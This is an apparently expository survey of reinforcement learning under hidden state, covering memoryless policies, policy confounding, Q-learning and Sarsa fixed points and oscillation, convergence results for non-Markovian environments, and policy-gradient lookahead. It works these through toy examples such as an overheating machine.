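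A learner that treats apparent rewards and transition probabilities as properties of the environment will choose different actions depending on how it collected its data. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) ran Q-learning on a problem with six states, two observations and two actions. They collected data with three fixed policies, which took the first action with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 after one observation and 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 after the other. The learned policies had returns of 0.0, 1.064 and 2.633, respectively. The last is the highest return that any deterministic memoryless policy can achieve on this problem. All three learners had unlimited access to the same environment and tried every action, which would have been enough to learn an optimal policy in an MDP.

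### The cost of confusing two states

Singh and colleagues use an even simpler problem than the machine to find out how much a memoryless agent can lose. The problem has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. Action A always leads to the first state and B to the second. The agent earns R if the state changes and −R if it stays the same. Since the last action determines the state, repeating an action earns −R and switching earns R.

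An agent that sees the state can switch states at every step. A deterministic memoryless agent always chooses the same action, because it always gets the same observation. At best, its first action changes the state and earns R, and every later action earns −R. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step earns 0 on average. One that alternates between A and B earns R at every step, except perhaps the first.

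| Policy | Return | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that sees the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternating A and B, worst start | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Memoryless, fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Memoryless, deterministic, best start | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

Subtracting the last row from the first gives a loss of 2γR/(1 − γ) from confusing just two states. Singh and colleagues conclude that the loss can be arbitrarily large, since R can be. Scaling every reward barely changes the problem, but the loss also grows without limit as a multiple of R when γ approaches 1, from 18R at γ = 0.9 to 198R at γ = 0.99. An algorithm that assumes an MDP can therefore do much worse even when the assumption is only slightly false.

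The coin beats the best deterministic policy by R(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is positive for γ above 0.5. The occupancy weights explain why. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it is in the first state with probability p, so A appears to earn (1 − 2p)R and B appears to earn (2p − 1)R. The action the agent chooses more often therefore looks worse. A deterministic policy puts all the weight on the state in which its action loses, and the two actions look equal only at p = 1/2.

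Flipping the coin still earns R/(1 − γ) less than an agent that sees the state would. The schedule recovers most of that difference, or all of it with a lucky start, so the best policy may have to change over time even though the environment does not. Singh and colleagues nevertheless set such schedules aside, because an agent needs some memory to keep track of time and could use that memory to work out the hidden state instead.

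The same ordering holds for the machine. Always running it slow earns 0 per step and always running it fast earns −4 in the long run. The best random policy earns 1/6. Alternating between fast and slow, starting with fast on a cool machine, earns 1.

Hidden states also make it harder to define the best policy. In an MDP with discounting, at least one policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues construct a problem in which raising the probability of one action increases the value of one observation and decreases the value of another, so no memoryless policy is best for both. They attribute this to a "dual effect", in which a new policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how often each observation comes from each hidden state. They therefore recommend judging memoryless policies by a single number, the average reward per step. They prove that this ranks policies the same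 way as the sum of the discounted values of all observations, each weighted by how often it occurs.

### How much do randomness and timing help?

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) gives an example that resembles guessing a code. There are n hidden states and n actions, and exactly one action fits each state. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while a wrong guess earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that always makes the same guess soon gets stuck in a state where it is wrong, and receives −1 every step after that. Guessing at random does better, averaging 2/n − 1 per step, or −0.8 for ten states.

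The best memoryless action may also be one that no fully informed agent would take. In another of their examples, two states look identical and offer the same two actions, but the action that earns a large reward in one state brings a large penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in either state but then leads to a large reward. A memoryless agent may do best to rely on this third action, which an agent that sees the state never needs. Montúfar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs, which depends on how many states share observations and not on the rewards.

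It is less clear how often randomness helps in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite benchmark results that cast doubt on any general advantage, and they search only for deterministic policies, partly because these are more predictable. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, show that the benefit of randomness depends on whether the policy may change over time. In their example, which has three states and no informative observations, the best fixed policy takes one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39. If the policy may follow a schedule, randomness adds nothing. A designer who writes the whole schedule in advance can calculate the probability of every hidden state at every step, and a random choice is then never worth more than the best deterministic one.

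Sinha and colleagues measured how much an agent can gain by following a schedule. In their example, an agent moves along a row of numbered squares, each with one correct action out of two. The correct action earns 1 and moves the agent forward one square, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only which of two colours its square is. With γ = 0.9, the best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of 4.022, and simulations suggest that randomness adds almost nothing. A policy that repeats every three steps gets 7.479, and an agent that remembers its actions gets the maximum of 10. The best policy with a longer cycle of four steps gets only 6.184, because a four-step cycle can't repeat a three-step pattern.

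None of this happens in an MDP, or when the agent acts on its belief state. In both cases, some fixed deterministic policy does at least as well as any other policy. If a random policy or a schedule beats every fixed deterministic policy, the agent's observation leaves out information relevant to its choice of action.

### Habits that work only on the usual path

The same shift in weights can also lead an agent to discard information that it does have. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*.

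The main example is a maze with two goals, one green and one purple. A signal at the starting square shows which goal is correct in the current episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It can always see its location but sees the signal only at the start. It has enough memory to remember the signal until the end of the episode.

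At first the agent wanders, and its location reveals little about the signal. Later it settles on one route for green and another for purple. From then on, being on the green route means that the signal was green. In the formula, the occupancy weight of "green" given a location on that route has risen from about one half to 1. The agent can forget the signal after its first move and still choose the right goal every time, as long as nothing pushes it off its route.

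Suau and colleagues define the problem with the *do-operator*, a notation from the study of causation. Let Φ(s) be the part of the available information that the agent uses. A policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R_π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R_π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the corresponding transition probabilities differ. The left side is the reward the agent finds when its own policy has brought it to Φ(s). For the right side, somebody sets Φ(s) from outside, and every state that matches it counts, including those the policy never visits. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns 1. An agent that somebody has simply put there may earn 1 or lose 1.

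To test whether trained agents form such habits, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other. Every resulting path was also possible in the original maze, so an agent that remembered the signal could still reach the correct goal. They also used two other small worlds. In *Key2Door*, the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor before it opens a door at the other. It always starts near the key in training, but in the test it starts near the door without the key. In *Diversion*, an obstacle forces the agent into a row that it normally never enters. The agent observes everything it needs, but it can learn to ignore which row it is in.

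They compared two common algorithms over ten training runs each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns only from data that its current policy has just produced. DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, also trains on stored experience from earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's test scores rose at first and then fell once the agent had settled on a route, although its scores in the training environment stayed high. DQN performed optimally in both the training and test environments, but only when it stored enough experience. It performed well on the ice with the last 100,000 experiences stored. With only the last 10,000, its test scores fell too, because nearly all the stored experience came from the same few routes.

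More varied behaviour helped in some cases. DQN coped with the ice even with the small store if it kept taking a random action 10% of the time instead of gradually phasing out exploration. PPO's test performance in the maze held up when random actions replaced 20% of its choices. But the added randomness was not enough in Key2Door.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Suau and colleagues changed the signal from green to purple in the stack of recent observations that PPO's network receives, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the change had a strong effect near the goals, which shows that the network had learned to use the signal where it matters for choosing a goal. After 100,000 steps, the network had unlearned this, and changing the signal had an effect only at the starting position.

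These tiny environments were designed to bring out the problem, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic ones. They do cite earlier reports of agents that relied on game timers or background clouds, which happened to correlate with the agent's progress.

### Does the advantage function help?

Algorithms like PPO adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to how good it was. The simplest measure of how good an action was is its Q-value. Many algorithms instead use the *advantage*, the Q-value minus the average value of the situation, mainly to reduce noise. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that the advantage also counteracts policy confounding.

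Suppose the agent's estimate of the average value depends only on Φ(s), while the Q-value comes from complete observed returns and so reflects the full state. Then one can write the advantage as

A(s, a) = [1 − P_π(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃]

where Q̃ is the average Q-value of all other combinations of state and action that share Φ(s). The first factor is small if the combination is common under the current policy and close to 1 if it is rare.

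Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Consider location 6, next to the door, and an agent that looks only at its location:

| Probability of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | +0.040 | −0.960 |
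| 0.9 | 0.999 | +0.006 | −0.994 |

The second column is an occupancy weight, which changes with the policy as the formula predicts. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it reaches location 6. The Q-values of moving right there stay at 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. If the agent learns from Q-values, every visit with the key makes moving right at location 6 more likely, and a visit without it has no effect. If the agent learns from advantages instead, visits with the key soon have almost no effect, while a rare visit without it strongly discourages moving right.

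In the experiments, agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three worlds, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the tests. This held for PPO and for REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier study. Suau attributes that failure to the way most implementations rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard size, which destroys the differences in scale. With the rescaling switched on, PPO again did badly in the Key2Door test. Larger batches partly made up for training on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the icy maze.

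In the maze experiments, the agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, whereas those trained on Q-values settled on one route per signal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied data, which also helped in the earlier study, rather than from the weighting of each sample. Suau makes no claim about larger problems and doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the true causes. The remedy can only keep an agent from discarding information it has, so it can't reveal the temperature to a memoryless agent running the machine.

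### Checking for moving estimates

An experimenter can test for policy dependence by holding the observation and action fixed, varying what the agent did beforehand, and checking whether the estimated rewards and transition probabilities change. This test doesn't require knowing what the hidden fact is.

Two batches of data from the machine are enough. The agent runs the machine fast with probability 1/6 in the first batch and 1/2 in the second. The average reward for a fast run should be +1 in the first batch and −1 in the second. The variance of a single reward is 36q(1 − q), which is 5 in the first batch and 9 in the second. With 100 fast runs in each batch, the difference of 2 has a standard error of √(14/100) = 0.37, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. We can make the same comparison for transitions by counting how often a fast run turns the lamp on in each batch.

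An experimenter who can choose the actions directly needs only a few steps to compare a fast run that follows a slow one with a fast run that follows another fast one. Prescribing the earlier actions is better than sorting an old log by them, because an agent with memory may have chosen those actions in response to something that also affects the reward. The experimenter should also run the two treatments in random order. If one were run early and the other late, gradual wear on the machine could produce the same difference.

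If apparent rewards or transition probabilities differ between policies, the observation is not a state, but this doesn't prove that the agent changed the hidden fact. In the online shop example, the shop's earlier behaviour affects who arrives at the games page but doesn't change anyone's age.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because two policies can produce the same weights by coincidence. Running the machine in the repeating pattern fast, fast, slow, slow gives an average of −1 per fast run, the same average as tossing a fair coin. A persistent exogenous fact, such as a visitor's age, can also leave every average unchanged. The comparison also detects only the effects of actions that the experimenter varied, so if the machine took a thousand steps to heat up, changing the last ten actions would reveal nothing.

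## What do value-learning algorithms settle on when states look alike?

A learner that treats observations as states can still converge. If one fixed policy collects all the data, Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values for an MDP built from the average rewards and transition probabilities observed under that policy. But most learners choose their actions from the same table they are updating, so these averages change during learning, and on some problems the learner never settles on a policy.

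### Two averaged equations

In their 1994 paper, Singh and colleagues worked out the limits of two algorithms. The simpler one is TD(0), a form of temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a given policy π and does not look for a better one. It keeps one number per observation and changes it after every step:

V(o) ← (1 − α) V(o) + α [r + γ V(o′)]

With hidden states, these numbers converge to the solution of

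V(o) = Σₛ P_π(s | o) [R_π(s) + γ Σ Pr_π(o′ | s) V(o′)]

where R_π(s) is the mean reward in hidden state s under the policy and the inner sum runs over next observations o′. Q-learning with data from a fixed policy μ converges to the solution of

Q(o, a) = Σₛ P_μ(s | o, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o′ | s, a) max Q(o′, a′)]

This is the ordinary equation for optimal Q-values, with the apparent reward and apparent transition probabilities in place of the real ones. In an MDP the weights P_μ drop out, so any policy that keeps trying every action in every state leads to the same table of Q-values. This freedom in how to explore is one of Q-learning's main attractions, and Singh and colleagues point out that it is lost when states are hidden.

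The theorem requires that μ gives every action a positive probability and that the hidden states have a single long-run distribution under it. The step sizes must satisfy the usual two conditions and never increase. Singh and colleagues first prove convergence for a learner that saves up its changes for many steps and then applies them all at once. By then the hidden states behind each table entry have occurred in nearly their long-run proportions, so the combined change is close to a planner's update in the averaged MDP, which shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. They then show that updating at every step makes no difference in the limit.

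The values TD(0) converges to can still be wrong for the policy. In one of their examples, two observations each lead, with no reward, to a third observation that two different states share. The agent then earns 2 if it came by one route and nothing if it came by the other. If both routes are equally common, TD(0) gives the shared observation a value of 1 and both earlier observations a value of γ. The correct values for the earlier ones are 2γ and 0. TD(0) gets them wrong because it bootstraps from the shared observation, whose value averages the two cases. Averaging the complete returns that follow each earlier observation would give the correct values.

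### The machine under a fixed policy

On the machine that runs hot, there is only one observation, so the Q-table has two entries. Suppose a fixed policy runs the machine fast with probability q at every step. The apparent reward for fast is 2 − 6q, the reward for slow is 0, and both actions lead to the same observation. With M for the larger of the two entries, the equations are

Q(fast) = 2 − 6q + γM

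Q(slow) = 0 + γM

Subtracting one entry from the other cancels the term γM, so the gap is 2 − 6q at any discount factor.

The gap is +1.4 for data collected at q = 1/10 and −1 for data collected at q = 1/2, so the greedy choice is fast in the first case and slow in the second. Both tables are exact solutions of their equations. With γ = 0.9, the first table's entry for fast is 14, the return an agent would get if every fast run earned 1.4 forever. An agent that acts on this table and always runs the machine fast gets 2 once and −4 on every later run, for a return of −34.

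How far off is the gap itself? An extra fast run leaves the machine hot for one step. On that step the agent runs it fast with probability q and then earns −4 instead of +2, so the extra run costs 6q one step later. Including this cost, the average advantage of one extra fast run over a slow one is

2 − 6q − 6γq

Q-learning's estimate includes the first two terms but omits the third. For γ = 0.9, the true advantage reaches zero at q = 0.175, but the learned gap doesn't reach zero until q = 0.333. Between these two rates, the learned value of fast is higher than that of slow, even though each extra fast run lowers the return. As γ approaches 1, the rate at which the true advantage reaches zero approaches 1/6, the rate with the highest average reward.

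TD(0) does better here because its single entry converges to q(2 − 6q)/(1 − γ), the policy's correct value averaged over hot and cool. A learner can therefore estimate its policy's average value correctly and still credit the wrong action for it.

### Policies that undermine themselves

Suppose the agent now chooses actions using its own table. It takes the greedy action with probability 0.9 and the other one with probability 0.1, a standard scheme called *ε-greedy* (here ε = 0.1). If slow is the greedy action, then q = 0.1 and the gap tends towards +1.4, which makes fast the greedy action. If fast is the greedy action, then q = 0.9 and the gap tends towards −3.4, which makes slow greedy again, so neither action stays greedy.

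With small step sizes, the learner stays between these extremes. Both entries drift towards 0 and stay nearly equal, while the greedy action keeps switching. Since the entry for fast has stopped drifting, the fast runs must average about 0, so the agent earns roughly what it would earn by never running the machine fast.

Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, constructed an episodic problem with the same defect, in which only one decision matters. At the start, the agent picks a long route or a short one. Both end in a room that looks the same, and on leaving it the agent receives +1 if it took the long route and −1 if it took the short one. With γ = 0.9, the long route is worth 0.81 and the short one −0.9.

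Suppose the long route is the greedy choice and ε = 0.1. Then 90% of visits to the room pay +1, and the room's value tends towards 0.8. The learner credits either route with that value, discounted by its length:

| Greedy choice | Learned value of the room | Learned value of the long route | Learned value of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | +0.8 | 0.648 | 0.72 |
| short | −0.8 | −0.648 | −0.72 |

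The short route looks better when the room looks good, because it gets there sooner, and the long route looks better when the room looks bad, because it delays the loss. Whichever route the agent prefers, the other eventually gets the higher value in the table. The same argument applies to *Sarsa*, which resembles Q-learning but whose target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum. The two algorithms make identical updates here because the agent has only one choice to make.

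Perkins stresses that this switching is harmful because one of the two policies is much worse than the other. In a second construction, the agent makes two choices in situations that look alike and receives a reward at the end, which is higher if it picks two different actions than if it repeats one. ε-greedy Sarsa with a small ε fails to settle there, no matter how many observed rewards it uses before bootstrapping.

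Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* shows that the oscillation is bounded for a version of Sarsa that changes its policy only between episodes. The paper considers an MDP with a value function that is linear in some adjustable weights. Aliasing is a special case, in which all the states behind one observation share a weight. The policy is fixed during each episode, so the updates pull the weights towards that policy's fixed point. The next episode may pull them towards a different point. But there are finitely many greedy policies, so all these points lie in some bounded region. Gordon proves that the weights end up in such a region with probability 1 and so cannot diverge, whereas with Q-learning and linear approximation they can.

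Gordon admits that the bound is too loose to give much reason to think the learned values are useful. For the machine, with γ = 0.9 and the two ε-greedy policies above, Sarsa's entry for fast is about −31 at one fixed point and 2.7 at the other, so a region that contains both is almost no help in choosing an action.

### Softer choices

Hidden state is one possible explanation for these cycles, since they don't occur in an MDP. Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, focus instead on how the agent picks its actions. A greedy or ε-greedy rule is discontinuous. When two entries are nearly tied, a tiny change in one can flip the policy, which abruptly changes the occupancy weights and therefore what the learner is estimating.

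The usual continuous alternative is *softmax*, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). The *temperature* τ sets how strongly the agent favours the better-looking action. With two actions, only the gap matters:

probability of fast = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ))

*On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) proves that in a POMDP, both algorithms have at least one fixed point under any continuous rule for selecting actions. A fixed point here is a table whose own policy generates data that reproduce the table. The machine illustrates why if we plot the policy the learner would adopt against the rate q at which the data were collected. For softmax at τ = 1, the curve falls smoothly from 0.88 at q = 0 to 0.02 at q = 1, so it has to cross the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The greedy curve stays at 1 until q = 1/3 and then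 drops to 0, so it never meets the diagonal.

At τ = 1, the crossing is near q = 0.40, where the gap is −0.40 and softmax gives a probability of 0.40. The agent then earns about −0.16 per step (0.40 × −0.40), which is worse than never running the machine fast.

| Temperature | Fast runs at the fixed point | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | −0.36 |
| 2 | 43% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.16 |
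| 0.5 | 38% | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 34% | −0.02 |
| limit as temperature falls to 0 | 33% | 0 |

No temperature gives a positive reward. If q were below 1/3, the gap would be positive and the agent would run the machine fast more than half the time, which is a contradiction. If q were above 1/2, the gap would be negative and the agent would run it fast less than half the time, also a contradiction. So every fixed point lies between 1/3 and 1/2, where fast runs lose on average. The best memoryless policy, which has q = 1/6 and earns 1/6 per step, is therefore not a fixed point at any temperature.

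Softmax's continuity removes the cycle in Perkins's problem with the two routes, but the algorithm always settles on choosing each route half the time. The room then has a value of exactly 0, both routes look equal, and the average return is −0.045, compared with 0.81 for the long route.

Even when a fixed point exists, a learner may not reach it. Perkins and Precup studied an algorithm that runs Sarsa under one policy until the estimates converge, computes a new policy from them, and repeats. They proved that the policies converge to a unique limit from any starting point, provided that every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the estimates.

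How weak the response must be depends on the environment, but we can calculate it for the machine. The softmax curve is never steeper than 1.5/τ, so for temperatures above 1.5 each round brings any two policies closer together, and the process converges. At τ = 1, the process doesn't converge from q = 0.1. The next policies have q = 0.80, 0.06, 0.84 and 0.05, and they eventually alternate between 0.04 and 0.85. There is still a fixed point at 0.40, but the process keeps jumping over it. A learner that adjusts the table and policy together in small steps does reach that fixed point.

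Perkins and Precup do not guarantee that the algorithm converges to a good policy. They expect that a weak response may limit performance, since the agent cannot fully exploit an action that it correctly estimates to be better. They suggest starting with a strong response and weakening it only if the policies fail to converge. On the machine, any temperature above 1.5 brings convergence, but to a policy that loses more than 0.2 per step.

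### Convergence without the Markov property

Recent work has mostly returned to a fixed policy for collecting data and studied the weakest additional conditions under which Q-learning converges. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) gives conditions based on long-run averages. The agent must try every combination of observation and action infinitely often, and for each combination the average reward and the frequencies of the next observation must converge to fixed limits with probability 1. With a step size of 1/n for the n-th update of an entry, the table then converges to the Q-values of the MDP defined by those limits. This holds whether the rewards depend on a hidden Markov state, on several other agents, or on a process with no simple model.

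The condition excludes some cases, such as an online shop with a single visitor who never leaves. The average profit from suggesting a game would settle at 10 in some runs and at 0 in others, depending on the visitor's age. Each run would converge, but no single MDP would describe them all.

Kara and Yüksel illustrate the gap between convergence and quality with a machine that breaks down. At each step the agent can repair the machine at a cost of 1, and a broken machine costs 1.5 per step. A hidden disturbance breaks the machine and makes any repair fail. The disturbance is present at the next step with probability 0.6 if it is present now, and 0.1 if it is not. The agent sees only whether the machine works. It explores by choosing to repair with probability 0.5 at each step, and it discounts future costs by a factor of 0.7 per step.

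Q-learning converges to the limit given by the theorem. The learned policy repairs the machine whenever it is broken, with a total discounted cost of about 1.66. If the agent also uses the previous observation, Q-learning finds a better policy, which waits one step after a breakdown before repairing and lowers the cost to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a machine that has just broken down was just hit by the disturbance, so an immediate repair has a 60% chance of failing. The first Q-table, which uses only the current observation, averages over new and old breakdowns, for which the chance of failure is 47%. This average depends on how the agent explored, because its repairs determine what share of the breakdowns it sees are old, although they don't influence the disturbance.

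Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a similar convergence theorem and isolate the part of each update that an MDP would not have. It is the difference between two predictions of the target, one from the complete history and one from the current observation and action alone. On the machine, a fast run after a slow one earns 2, but the average for all fast runs is 2 − 6q, so the difference is +6q. A fast run after another fast one earns −4, for a difference of −6(1 − q). The former occurs with probability 1 − q and the latter with probability q, and

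(1 − q) × 6q − q × 6(1 − q) = 0

The table converges because the extra term averages out, but the term can still be large after a limited number of steps. Unlike ordinary noise, it is predictable from the past, and without further assumptions Chandak and colleagues could not find a good bound on how fast it shrinks. They call this the "curse of non-Markovianity".

They also bound the distance between the learned Q-values and the best that an agent with a complete memory could have. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that knowing the full history never changes the probability of any event at the next step by more than ε. Then every learned Q-value is within

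ε/(1 − γ)²

of the corresponding Q-value for the full history. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the error is at most 0.1 on a scale that runs up to 10. An agent that acts greedily on such values loses at most 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 2 compared with the optimum. So this is a guarantee of quality, but only for problems that are very nearly Markovian already. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 100, which is the whole scale. On the machine, the history reveals the temperature and so fixes the outcome of a fast run, while the table has only the mixture. That puts ε at 1/2 or more for any q, and the bound at γ = 0.9 is at least 50 on a scale of 10.

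*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends earlier results to *soft* Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the target with a smoothed version and produces a softmax policy. Many practical algorithms add a similar smoothing term to encourage exploration. As in the earlier results, the data come from a fixed policy, and the limit depends on that policy. The proof allows the agent to have a summary of its past as well as the current observation, and also covers policies that repeat on a schedule.

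Sinha and colleagues consider the randomness of the final policy a big advantage, since random memoryless policies can beat deterministic ones. The machine example supports this only in part. With τ = 1 and data collected at q = 1/2, the learned gap of −1 produces a policy that runs the machine fast 27% of the time and earns +0.10 per step, better than either deterministic policy. With data collected at q = 1/10, the learned policy runs it fast 80% of the time and loses 2.3 per step. This learner does not act on its own table while learning, so its final policy can fall on either side of the fixed point at q = 0.40.

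*Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that soft Q-learning converges for summaries with arbitrary memory, again with a fixed policy for collecting data, but notes that a general non-Markovian environment lacks the structure needed to bound the loss from using the learned policy. Learners that estimate Q-values with a linear formula instead of a table are not guaranteed to converge in general. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) recovers the guarantee by dividing the inputs into a finite number of cells, which reduces the problem to the table case.

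### When the limit is also the optimum

No theorem of this type could guarantee finding the best memoryless policy on every problem with a reasonable amount of computation. As Perkins notes, Littman showed that finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard even when the POMDP is fully known. Guarantees of policy quality therefore have to be limited to restricted classes of problems.

One restriction is that states which look alike are alike. Kara and Yüksel consider an agent that sees a continuous quantity, such as a temperature in degrees, only in coarse bands. If costs and transitions change smoothly with the true value, the loss from using the learned policy is at most proportional to the width of the widest band, so it approaches zero as the bands get narrower. The constant of proportionality can be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with costs and next states that change by at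 most one unit per unit of temperature, it is 2,000, so even with bands 0.001 units wide, the bound on the loss is 2.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) instead requires only that all histories leading to the same observation have the same optimal Q-value for each action. Rewards and transitions may differ widely between hidden states as long as the discounted totals agree. Suppose an action earns 0.9 at once and nothing later in one hidden state, but nothing at once and 1 at the next step in another that looks the same. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 in both.

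The apparent reward for this action can be anything from 0 to 0.9, depending on which hidden state the agent's policy tends to produce. The apparent transition probabilities also change with the policy, but the Q-value stays at 0.9. At the optimal Q-values, all the bracketed terms in the fixed-point equation are equal, so their average doesn't depend on the weights. Q-learning then converges to the optimal values whichever policy collects the data, even though the observations are not Markovian. Q-learning can therefore succeed when the apparent rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy.

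The machine is far from meeting this condition. With γ = 0.9, an agent that could see the temperature would value a fast run at 10.5 on a cool machine and 4.5 on a hot one. Both runs leave the machine hot, so the expected later rewards are the same and the whole difference of 6 comes from the immediate reward.

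## Do policy gradients and longer lookahead avoid the error?

On the machine that runs hot, Q-learning overrates a fast run because it leaves out the reward lost to heat on the next step. *Policy gradient* methods can count that loss by adding up all the rewards that actually followed each action. They adjust the action probabilities directly to raise the expected return, and use value estimates only as an aid or not at all.

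### A gradient without a model

Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in a memoryless policy π_θ(a | o). The probability of a whole episode, including its hidden states, is

P(episode) = Pr(s₀) × Πₜ Pr(oₜ | sₜ) π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The expected return J is the sum of P(episode) × G over all possible episodes, where G is the episode's return. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

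∇J = E[G ∇log P(episode)]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting, observation and transition probabilities do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and only the policy's own terms remain:

∇J = E[G Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)]

This is the *score-function* gradient, and the algorithm that follows it is REINFORCE. The agent can compute everything inside the brackets from what it observed, did and received. The derivation does not assume that oₜ summarises the past, so the average over many episodes is the correct gradient even if the observations are not Markovian.

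For a softmax policy with one adjustable number per observation and action, the sum over t is the number of times the agent took the action minus the number expected under its policy, all divided by the temperature, as Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling point out in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. Suppose the machine's twelve-step log came from a policy that ran it fast half the time, at temperature 1. The log has seven fast steps where six were expected, and a total reward of −4, so the estimated gradient for fast is −4 × (7 − 6) = −4. The update correctly makes fast steps less likely, but the estimate is smaller in magnitude than the average over all possible twelve-step runs, which is −10.5. A run with five fast steps, two of them on a hot machine, would have earned −2 and given an estimate of +2, which has the wrong sign.

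Two refinements reduce this noise without adding bias. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so each action needs only the return Gₜ from its own step onwards. The learner may also subtract a baseline bₜ that does not depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − bₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ)]

The baseline may even depend on the hidden state, if a simulator supplies it.

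### How far ahead must the machine's agent look?

For the machine, the only adjustable number is q, the probability of running it fast. The gradient at each step is then the average return after a fast run minus the average return after a slow one. The fast run itself earns 2 − 6q on average, and the heat it leaves behind lowers the expected reward on the next step by 6q. Later rewards are unaffected, because the next action determines the temperature from then on. Without discounting, the full advantage of fast over slow is

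2 − 6q − 6q = 2 − 12q

This is also the derivative of the average reward, q(2 − 6q). It is zero at q = 1/6, the best memoryless policy.

Most practical algorithms don't wait for the full return. They train a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow, alongside the *actor*, which is the policy. The critic's one-step error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

and the actor uses the sum δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … in place of Gₜ − bₜ. The *lookahead parameter* λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the first error counts. At 1, the critic's later estimates cancel in pairs and leave the full return minus V(oₜ).

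The machine always produces the same observation, so V is the same number at every step and drops out of the comparison between fast and slow. Even a perfectly accurate V can't help. What remains is an estimated gap of 2 − 6q − 6γλq, and the actor comes to rest at

q = 1 / (3(1 + γλ))

| Lookahead (λ), with γ close to 1 | Fast runs at the resting point | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0 |
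| 0.5 | 22.2% | 0.148 |
| 0.9 | 17.5% | 0.166 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.167 |

A moderate λ is enough here because the machine's heat lasts for only one step. If a fast run instead made the machine hot 20 steps later, the heat's effect on reward would enter the estimate with a weight of λ²⁰, which is 0.12 for λ = 0.9 and 0.82 for λ = 0.99. The actor would settle at q = 0.30 with λ = 0.9 and at q = 0.18 with λ = 0.99. Whether a given λ is high enough depends on how long the hidden effect takes to show up in the rewards.

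### What full returns do not solve

Looking further ahead makes the estimate noisier. At q = 0.2 the machine's true gap is 2 − 12 × 0.2 = −0.4. A learner that adds up two rewards per trial needs about 220 trials of each action to estimate this gap with a standard error of 0.2. If it adds up 100 rewards, it needs about 4,900, because the other 98 rewards add noise but no information about the action. Leaving those rewards out requires knowing in advance how long the heat lasts.

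A correct gap also doesn't justify a large change of policy. At q = 0.1 the full advantage of fast is +0.8, but an agent that responds by always running the machine fast will earn −4 per step in the long run. ε-greedy learners can therefore keep switching on such problems, even with full returns. On the machine, fast looks better at q = 0.1 and worse at q = 0.9 for every value of λ.

Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proposed a method in 1995 that combines full returns with small steps. It estimates a Q-value for every observation and action from the rewards that followed, minus the average reward per step. It then moves the policy a small fraction ε of the way towards the actions that look best. They prove that the average reward changes by

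ε Σₒ P(o) [maxₐ Q(o, a) − V(o)]

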